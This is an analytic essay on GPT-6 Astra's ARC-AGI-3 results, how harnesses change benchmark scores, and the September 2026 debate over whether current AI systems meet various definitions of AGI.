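Astra's records in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* look very different from other models', most clearly in the notes it wrote. For each game, Astra made up a compact set of symbols as it played and used them to record where objects were, how they interacted and which steps came next. One note read "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", a sequence of changes to two coloured mechanisms. Another listed each control's coordinates and effect. Other models had written similar notes, but Astra's were more precise and held more information.

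The models of early 2026 had mostly failed at this step of turning an observed effect into a written rule. A rule in symbols can also be wrong, so in a separate test where Astra could run code, it wrote a program for a maze game that compared its predictions with what happened.

With the provider adapter and maximum reasoning effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that the strongest models either fail to understand a game or, once they understand it, play about as efficiently as people do. It had expected AI to still need more exploration than people even after it could complete the games.

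The comparison covers only actions. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. Astra used few moves but a lot of computation. That tradeoff is optional in a game, but using few actions is very valuable when each experiment takes a week or uses up a rare sample.

### Should an evaluator test the model or the whole system?

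Astra's two headline scores differ by 37 percentage points, and the gap was larger still at lower levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the standard harness, Astra kept only the reasoning it wrote in its visible notes. The adapter preserved Astra's hidden reasoning between moves and compacted long conversations. In the runs where Astra completed a game with both harnesses, the adapter also halved the amount of text Astra processed.

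The bottom row is odd. If "none" switches reasoning off, there should be little hidden reasoning to preserve, yet the adapter added more than 60 points. Compaction may explain much of that gain, or the model may do some reasoning in a form that the setting doesn't control. ARC Prize has not separated the effects of compaction and preserved reasoning for Astra.

ARC Prize gives every company's model the same minimal interface so that scores are comparable. The interface supplies all the information needed to solve each game, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should manage with it. ARC Prize also wants to measure the intelligence of the model, not that of the people who build software around it.

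The last concern is well founded. Before launching ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize paid researchers to build harnesses using three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on other games. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The researchers had evidently supplied a strategy that suited only some games. The problem is older than ARC-AGI-3. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that an outside company's software raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54%, at almost forty times the price per puzzle.

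Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind reach the opposite conclusion, that tests should cover whole systems. They point out that people use whole systems, and argue that results for a model stripped of its normal components would not show how it performs in use. They add that the human brain also has different but connected systems, so machines are not unique in being made of modules. Their main condition is that people and machines should have the same aids.

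That condition favours the adapter here. A human tester remembers on move 30 what they concluded on move 12. A person in the position of a model on the standard harness would have their memory wiped after every move, keeping only a short note of whatever had seemed important. That would test their note-taking more than their ability to learn a game. Keeping a model's reasoning gives it something the human testers also had, whereas a tool for running code would give it something they lacked.

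The 99.9% score is the better measure of whether the system can explore and work out rules, because the adapter contains no knowledge of the games. The 62.7% score is more useful for comparing models and for predicting how Astra will perform when a developer uses it without those features. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* rightly objects to the widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which mixes the two conditions. On the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result.

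#### Harnesses built for the games

Results are harder to interpret when the software around a model contains a method for playing. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) present one such system, Schema, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Schema has the model write the game's rules as a program, test the program against everything the model has seen, and use it to plan moves. With Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, Schema scored 99% on the public games in July, when the best official score was below 31%.

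The models could evidently write and test such programs, but didn't adopt the method on their own, so in that sense Schema supplied part of the ability to explore. The score is also generous, because when a first run scored below 80 on a game, a stronger model played it again and the researchers kept the better result. ARC Prize doesn't accept scores on the public games as evidence of progress, since anyone can study the games beforehand. To demonstrate the problem, it released a program that scores 100% on them by replaying human moves.

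People who build such harnesses have also found that simpler ones can work better. Tufa Labs won a prize in June with a 27-billion-parameter model that explored by writing and running Python. The team reported that the model played worse with hand-made tools than when it was left to improvise (ARC Prize).

### What the games leave out

ARC Prize itself points out that the games are deterministic and closed-ended. In a deterministic game, the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, so one trial can show what a key does. The gambler needed about ten pulls to learn something useful about machine B, because a single loss proved little. A perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 is therefore no evidence that a system knows how often to repeat a noisy experiment, or when a surprising result is just chance.

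In a closed-ended game, the designers have fixed a goal and made sure that a player can reach it, usually within 20 minutes. The player has to discover the goal but not decide whether it is worth pursuing. The player can also restart a level, and nothing it does causes lasting harm, so the games do not test whether an agent recognises experiments that are too dangerous to try.

### Noisier and real settings

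In an early demonstration that language models could run real experiments, Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues (2023) connected GPT-4 to web search, a code interpreter and laboratory robots, as described in *Autonomous chemical research with large language models*. Their system, Coscientist, looked up how to carry out two well-known reactions that join carbon atoms, wrote the instructions for the equipment and made the intended products. When its code for a heating device failed, it consulted the manual and corrected the code. Coscientist acted on real equipment and received feedback from it, but the reactions were already in the literature, so it was following known rules more than discovering new ones.

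A larger trial came closer to exploration. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed experiments for Ginkgo's automated laboratory to lower the cost of making a protein without living cells. The model proposed mixtures of ingredients, received the measurements and proposed the next batch. Over six rounds, the laboratory tested more than 36,000 mixtures, and the cost fell to 40% below the best earlier result. GPT-5 also had to cope with noisy biological measurements, whereas ARC-AGI-3 has no such noise.

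The result is useful, but we can learn little from it about how efficiently GPT-5 explored. With 36,000 trials, a system can succeed even if many of them are uninformative, and no human team or standard optimisation program worked on the same problem with the same budget for comparison. People had also chosen the protein, the goal and the measure of success, and they still handled the reagents and helped to improve the procedures.

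METR found in evaluations it designed that models have more trouble when they must decide for themselves what is worth investigating. In Andon Labs' San Francisco shop, each stock order was in effect a test of what would sell, with sales as a noisy result, and the agent kept buying candles.

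## Would a system with all three abilities be an AGI?

A system with all three abilities would not be an AGI by most definitions. It could judge itself accurately, plan well and find any information it needed, yet still be unable to follow a film or remember last week's work. People began publicly disputing what else AGI requires in September 2026, when two executives declared that it had arrived.

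### The claims of September 2026 and the replies

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, ended his press briefing on GPT-6 Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), Brockman personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. On 6 September, Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that AGI had arrived.

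Neither executive gave a definition, a test or a standard of evidence, as the AGI Society pointed out a few days later. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, Brockman agreed that the meaning of intelligence is still unsettled. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, reports that Huang had defined AGI in March as the ability to create a company worth $1 billion, but did not mention that definition in September. The analyst Gil Luria told Roytburg that Astra's ability to build such a company would remain hypothetical until someone saw it happen.

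Huang also had a stake in the answer, since OpenAI trained Astra on about 100,000 Nvidia chips. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI industry, called the post an attempted "takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat", quoted in Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. On the day of Huang's post, OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently dismissed AGI as an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026).

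ARC Prize, whose benchmark Astra had just nearly completed, wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human, and the games in its benchmark cover only a small part of that. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age that he expected researchers to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do but Astra cannot, though he gave no example. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney did not believe that Astra was AGI, because she thought no definition was stable enough to support the judgement. OpenAI has used both the definition in its charter and "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". Johnson asked which humans the second definition meant, at what, and with which tools.

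The AGI Society compared Astra with tests that researchers have proposed, from Turing's imitation game to the coffee test, in which a robot has to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. It found that no test is generally accepted, and that nobody had directly tested Astra on some of the proposed dimensions of intelligence. It relied on results from earlier GPT models for the imitation game.

### The Marcus–Brundage tasks

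One of the most concrete tests on the AGI Society's list comes from a bet. On 30 December 2024 Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, listed ten tasks. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, wins if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, in the judgement of an agreed panel. Marcus would then give $2,000 to charity, and Brundage will give $20,000 if AI falls short. Both accept that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality. The tasks fall into three levels:

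- **Ordinary adults:** follow a new film and know when to laugh; answer searching questions about a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries without invented facts; learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours.
- **Experts:** write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description.
- **The most proficient people:** write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre discoveries; turn published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

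A system that manages eight tasks must succeed at two or more of the four hardest, which hardly any person could do. Roytburg uses the list to make the "well-educated adult" standard concrete, but the list is far more demanding than that standard. It is lenient about exploration, however, because a system could fail the video game and the scientific discovery, the two tasks that require the most exploration, and still reach eight.

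According to *On Progress Toward AGI*, a discussion on Physics Forums, Marcus wrote when Astra appeared that he knew of no AI that had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof followed within days. A solution to a Millennium Prize problem has a good claim to be Nobel-calibre, although the dispute over where the method came from makes it harder to say how little people contributed. Astra put that proof into checkable form, but the bet requires success with 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. Marcus's statement may therefore already be out of date for one task, while the evidence for eight tasks is far from complete.

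### Judgement without competence

A system with all three abilities would not necessarily be an AGI. The repair system, for example, could judge its knowledge, plan its checks and gather information perfectly, and still know only about washing machines.

Having the three abilities in every field would not be enough either. A system that cannot understand speech, calculates badly and writes clumsily could still know all this, plan around it and ask for help at the right moments. Its users could trust it, but they would have to do most of the work. On the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues, the items closest to the three abilities are worth 6 points out of 100. Google DeepMind's framework has eight faculties besides metacognition and executive functions, including perception, memory and social cognition.

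A better argument is that a system could use the three abilities to acquire the others. A system that notices it lacks a skill, plans how to learn it and finds the right material could eventually learn anything a person can, but only if it keeps what it learns.

### Lasting learning

Hendrycks and colleagues give long-term memory storage 10 of their 100 points, and GPT-5 scored zero on it in October 2025. ARC Prize's definition also depends on learning, since a system that soon forgets a skill has hardly acquired it.

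A language model's parameters normally stay fixed after training. The model can learn from the text in front of it, but it loses that knowledge when the session ends unless the harness has saved it. Forrester, a consultancy, judges that Astra can learn within a session but that this learning "dies with the run". That is an assessment rather than a measurement, and ARC-AGI-3 can't settle the question because it tests learning within a single game. Notes saved by a harness can carry facts between sessions, but they are less suited to skills that are hard to write down, such as judging which clients will dispute a bill.

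Suppose a bookkeeping job takes 20 hours to learn and 5 hours a month to do. A person who remembers how to do it spends 80 hours on it in the first year. A system that forgets the job each month has to spend the 20 hours again every time, for a total of 300. If good notes cut each relearning to 2 hours, the total falls to 102. Notes can therefore remove most of the disadvantage in a job whose lessons can be written down.

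In the comments on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, David Duffy compares language models to people with Korsakoff's syndrome, who struggle to form new memories, and argues that such deficits do not rule out general intelligence. The comparison is persuasive about intelligence in a conversation, but it gives little support to the claim that a forgetful system could learn whatever it lacked. People with severe amnesia rely on skills they acquired earlier and usually cannot take up a new profession.

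### Posing one's own problems

In *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, Roitblat (2025) argues that a general system must be able to frame problems as well as solve them. Blocksworld problems come with a goal and a set of allowed moves, but many real problems have no definite goal or known moves until people supply them. People also supply the training data, the network design, the measure of success and the prompt. Roitblat calls this dependence "anthropogenic debt" and thinks models contribute little beyond adjusting their parameters.

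One of Roitblat's examples asks whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares left on a checkerboard after two opposite corners, both red, are removed. A computer could try every arrangement, but counting the colors is enough to show that they can't. Each domino covers one red square and one black one, and the board now has 30 red squares and 32 black ones. Roitblat thought that models could repeat such an insight from their training text but could not have one about a problem nobody had solved. The Navier–Stokes proof makes that view very hard to maintain. It does not refute the point about framing, because mathematicians had stated the problem exactly long before any model worked on it.

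People's abilities and goals also come partly from outside. Evolution shaped their brains, other people taught them to speak, and employers set most of the problems they work on. A fair but more modest requirement would be that a system can turn a vague worry into a question worth answering. For example, a shopkeeper might stop asking how to attract more customers and ask why the existing ones don't return. Current systems are weak at this. METR found that models have more trouble when they must decide what is worth investigating, and people at OpenAI still set the priorities for its automated research.

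In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) reject the requirement that a general intelligence form its own goals. They compare language models to the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as a source that answers accurately but only when asked. Will Conner, commenting on Daily Nous, objects that general intelligence plausibly includes forming new goals in unfamiliar situations, and that the comparison merely assumes it does not. The disagreement also affects independent information gathering. This is a weaker requirement, because the system must raise questions unprompted but only in the service of a goal it already has, yet the oracle would not meet it either.

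### Open-ended invention

After Astra's result, ARC Prize said future benchmarks might test open-ended innovation. Goertzel told Musser that Astra only did things he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. A system passes the Lovelace test, an older proposal on the AGI Society's list, if it produces something its designers cannot explain by how they built it.

Invention is hard to test because an examiner has to recognise a good answer without having specified it. Roitblat doubts that any benchmark could do this. In the Marcus–Brundage bet, judges decide instead, which is slow but doesn't require specifying the answer in advance.

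If AGI requires invention, the requirement must also specify how inventive a system has to be. According to Erika Johnson of their university, Chen and colleagues' comment places revolutionary discoveries in a "superhuman" tier that few people reach, and so does not require them. Most adults never write a prize-winning book, but they do improvise a costume from curtains or find a use for a broken tool. Evidence about famous theorems is little help in judging whether a system has that kind of inventiveness, and Goertzel's impression of one model is too informal to settle the question.

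### Physical skill

The coffee test requires a body, whereas Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" excludes physical tasks. Marcus and Brundage left cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen out of their bet because they did not want the outcome to depend on advances in hardware, and because Brundage had paid less attention to robotics.

Chen and colleagues regard the demand for a body as a bias in favour of humans, because people would call a disembodied alien intelligent if it communicated by radio, and Stephen Hawking's paralysis did not make him less intelligent. Daniel Story replies on Daily Nous that their own definition of AGI, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, is based on humans. If controlling one's movements is among those tasks, the alien may be intelligent without being an AGI. Conner adds that people who require a body usually do so because of the feedback it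 provides, not the body itself.

If limbs matter only as a source of feedback, software can get much of that feedback without them, by running experiments in a game or through laboratory equipment. An economic definition of AGI is harder to meet without limbs. A system that cannot cook, nurse or lay bricks may still do most economically valuable work, but only if "most" excludes those jobs or gives them little weight.

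### Adding up the abilities of different systems

The AGI Society warns against crediting Astra with everything OpenAI's models have done, because Astra only formalised the Navier–Stokes proof that another model had found. Marcus and Brundage similarly rule out using ten completely separate systems, but they allow some tailoring to each task, within a budget of roughly $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work.

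A combination of models can still reasonably count as one system, provided that the combination itself assigns work to its parts. If an employee reads each request and forwards it to the mathematics model or the writing model, the generality comes from the employee. The user has a single system with several components when a coordinating model does the forwarding, detects a poor result and tries another part.

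Some abilities combine more easily than others. One model can find a proof and another can check it, because a formal proof has the same meaning for both. A model can also use a separate program for planning. Self-assessment is much harder to transfer between models. Suppose Model A accurately predicts which questions it can answer, and Model B plans very well but cannot predict when it will fail. Joining them does not produce a planner that can predict its own failures, because A's predictions cover only A's answers. The combined system has to learn where B fails, and an evaluator has to test its self-assessment again. Top scores from three different models, one for each ability, therefore do not show that combining the models would produce a system with all three.

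### The case that AGI is already here

Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that language models were already general. Agüera y Arcas now describes language as an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader capacity (Musser). He sees no clean separation between language and reasoning in language models, whereas some people who lose language through brain damage can still do mathematics or play chess.

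Chen and colleagues reach the same conclusion by considering how people judge one another's intelligence. People rely on conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside anyone's head, and no single test is decisive. Johnson describes three tiers of evidence: ordinary conversation and literacy, expert performance such as olympiad gold medals, and revolutionary discovery. Chen and colleagues credited the models of early 2026 with the first two. They do not think general intelligence requires perfection, mastery of every subject, a human-like design or superhuman ability. Some object that models need far more data than children do. Chen and colleagues answer that a chess master who took ten years to learn plays as well as one who took a single year.

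That answer works for a finished skill, but less well for a system that constantly faces new tasks, because such a system cannot spend ten years on each.

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus reply that Chen and colleagues confuse good performance with intelligence. They note that pigeons can learn to pick out photographs that contain people, including new photographs, without reasoning flexibly about people. Tim Maudlin similarly argues on Daily Nous that a big enough table of ready-made replies could pass any typed test without any intelligence. Roitblat calls it a logical fallacy to infer intelligence from success.

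Success on many varied and unseen tasks does not prove how a system succeeded, but it makes a narrow trick less likely, because most tricks would fail on some of the tasks. Roitblat's example of a trick was to have people label every possible puzzle in an early ARC benchmark in advance. Such labels would help little in the unpublished games of ARC-AGI-3, where a player has to discover the rules by acting.

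Quattrociocchi and colleagues have a stronger point about self-assessment. In one comparison, people and models often gave news sources the same final ratings. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people often lowered their confidence or withheld judgement, while models tended to classify the source confidently. Quattrociocchi and colleagues are weaker on the history of the term AGI. They present economic definitions as a later dilution of it, but Gubrud's original use was already about replacing people at work.

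Forrester also concludes that AGI is here, though "just barely competent". In August 2025 it had defined AGI as software that pursues goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating and building its own tools. The lowest stage in this definition requires a system to identify gaps in its knowledge, but not to fill them reliably. By that standard, an AGI can still be poor at independent information gathering.

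### The case against AGI as a goal

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would rather not ask whether a system is an AGI. They argue that the pursuit of AGI creates an illusion of consensus. It also encourages weak science, they say, because a vague goal lets researchers interpret almost any result as progress after the fact. A third problem is what they call "generality debt", where developers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off difficult decisions. For example, a hospital that buys a "general" assistant may not decide which tasks it should do, or how many errors are acceptable, until it is already in use.

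They are sceptical even of the ARC benchmarks, because media attention turns such tests into a race for the top score. Shortly after the claim of an AGI era, Brockman announced on X that Astra had saturated ARC-AGI-3, which fits that worry.

Self-assessment, planning and information gathering are the kind of specific goals that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues prefer, because an evaluator can measure each one without deciding what AGI is. But some contracts and policies use the term AGI, so somebody has to decide whether their conditions apply.

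### An audit of the definitions

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, examines how well definitions of AGI would serve that purpose. The audit scores each definition as high, partial or low on five questions:

1. Can competent people agree on the outcome of a test based on it?
2. Does it require breadth that nobody can narrow after seeing the results?
3. Does it make clear whether a system must set its own goals?
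4. Does it specify the people or standard for comparison?
5. Will it mean the same over time?

The audit separately records who wrote the definition, who profits from a verdict, who certifies success and who can change the rules. No definition scored high on all five questions. Definitions based on human mental tests or on efficient learning scored high on three, and those based on outperforming people at chosen tasks scored high on none.

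Aguilera Briones then tested a typical claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim could be established only under the performance-based definition. Its comparison with a well-educated adult comes from the mental-test definition, but that definition requires the adult's whole range of abilities. Definitions based on efficient learning or levels of ability did not support the claim either, and the economic definition required evidence about work that nobody had supplied.

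One person chose, scored and applied the definitions. The evidence came from 2024 and 2025, when the best competition entry scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2. The table shows how a similar set of definitions applies to Astra, using evidence from late 2026.

| Definition | Is GPT-6 Astra an AGI? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| An open-ended range of tasks without direct training (Agüera y Arcas and Norvig) | Yes | Weaker models already qualified in 2023 |
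| Forrester's lowest stage | Yes, barely | It builds tools and learns within a session |
| "Competent" on Google DeepMind's levels | Undecided | Nobody has written the full benchmark |
| Most economically valuable work (OpenAI's charter) | Undecided | 41.4% on office automation; no published GDPval result |
| Any human skill, learned as efficiently (ARC Prize) | Not established | The games are too narrow a test |
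| Eight of the ten Marcus–Brundage tasks | Not established | Evidence for one or two at most |
| A score of 100% (Hendrycks and colleagues) | No | No lasting memory of its own |

Financial markets provide indirect evidence on the economic definition. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that if investors expected AI to speed up growth, real interest rates should rise by about one percentage point for each extra point of growth. Real rates have risen by three to four points since 2021, partly because of spending on AI, but Astra's release added little. Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found that long-term yields have on average fallen slightly around major model releases. These figures measure what investors expect, and a system might be able to do most work years before companies let it.

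Since the audit, the evidence has changed most on efficient learning. The systems failed the test in 2025. Astra has now passed a harder one, but ARC Prize still doesn't call it an AGI because the test covers too little.

Giving Astra all three abilities in full would change whether it counts as an AGI under only some definitions. It might then meet the economic definition, because much office work depends on planning and on asking the right person. It could also meet the metacognitive prerequisites in Google DeepMind's levels of AGI. The three abilities would not give it the lasting memory that Hendrycks and colleagues require, though Agüera y Arcas and Norvig would have called the system an AGI without that memory.
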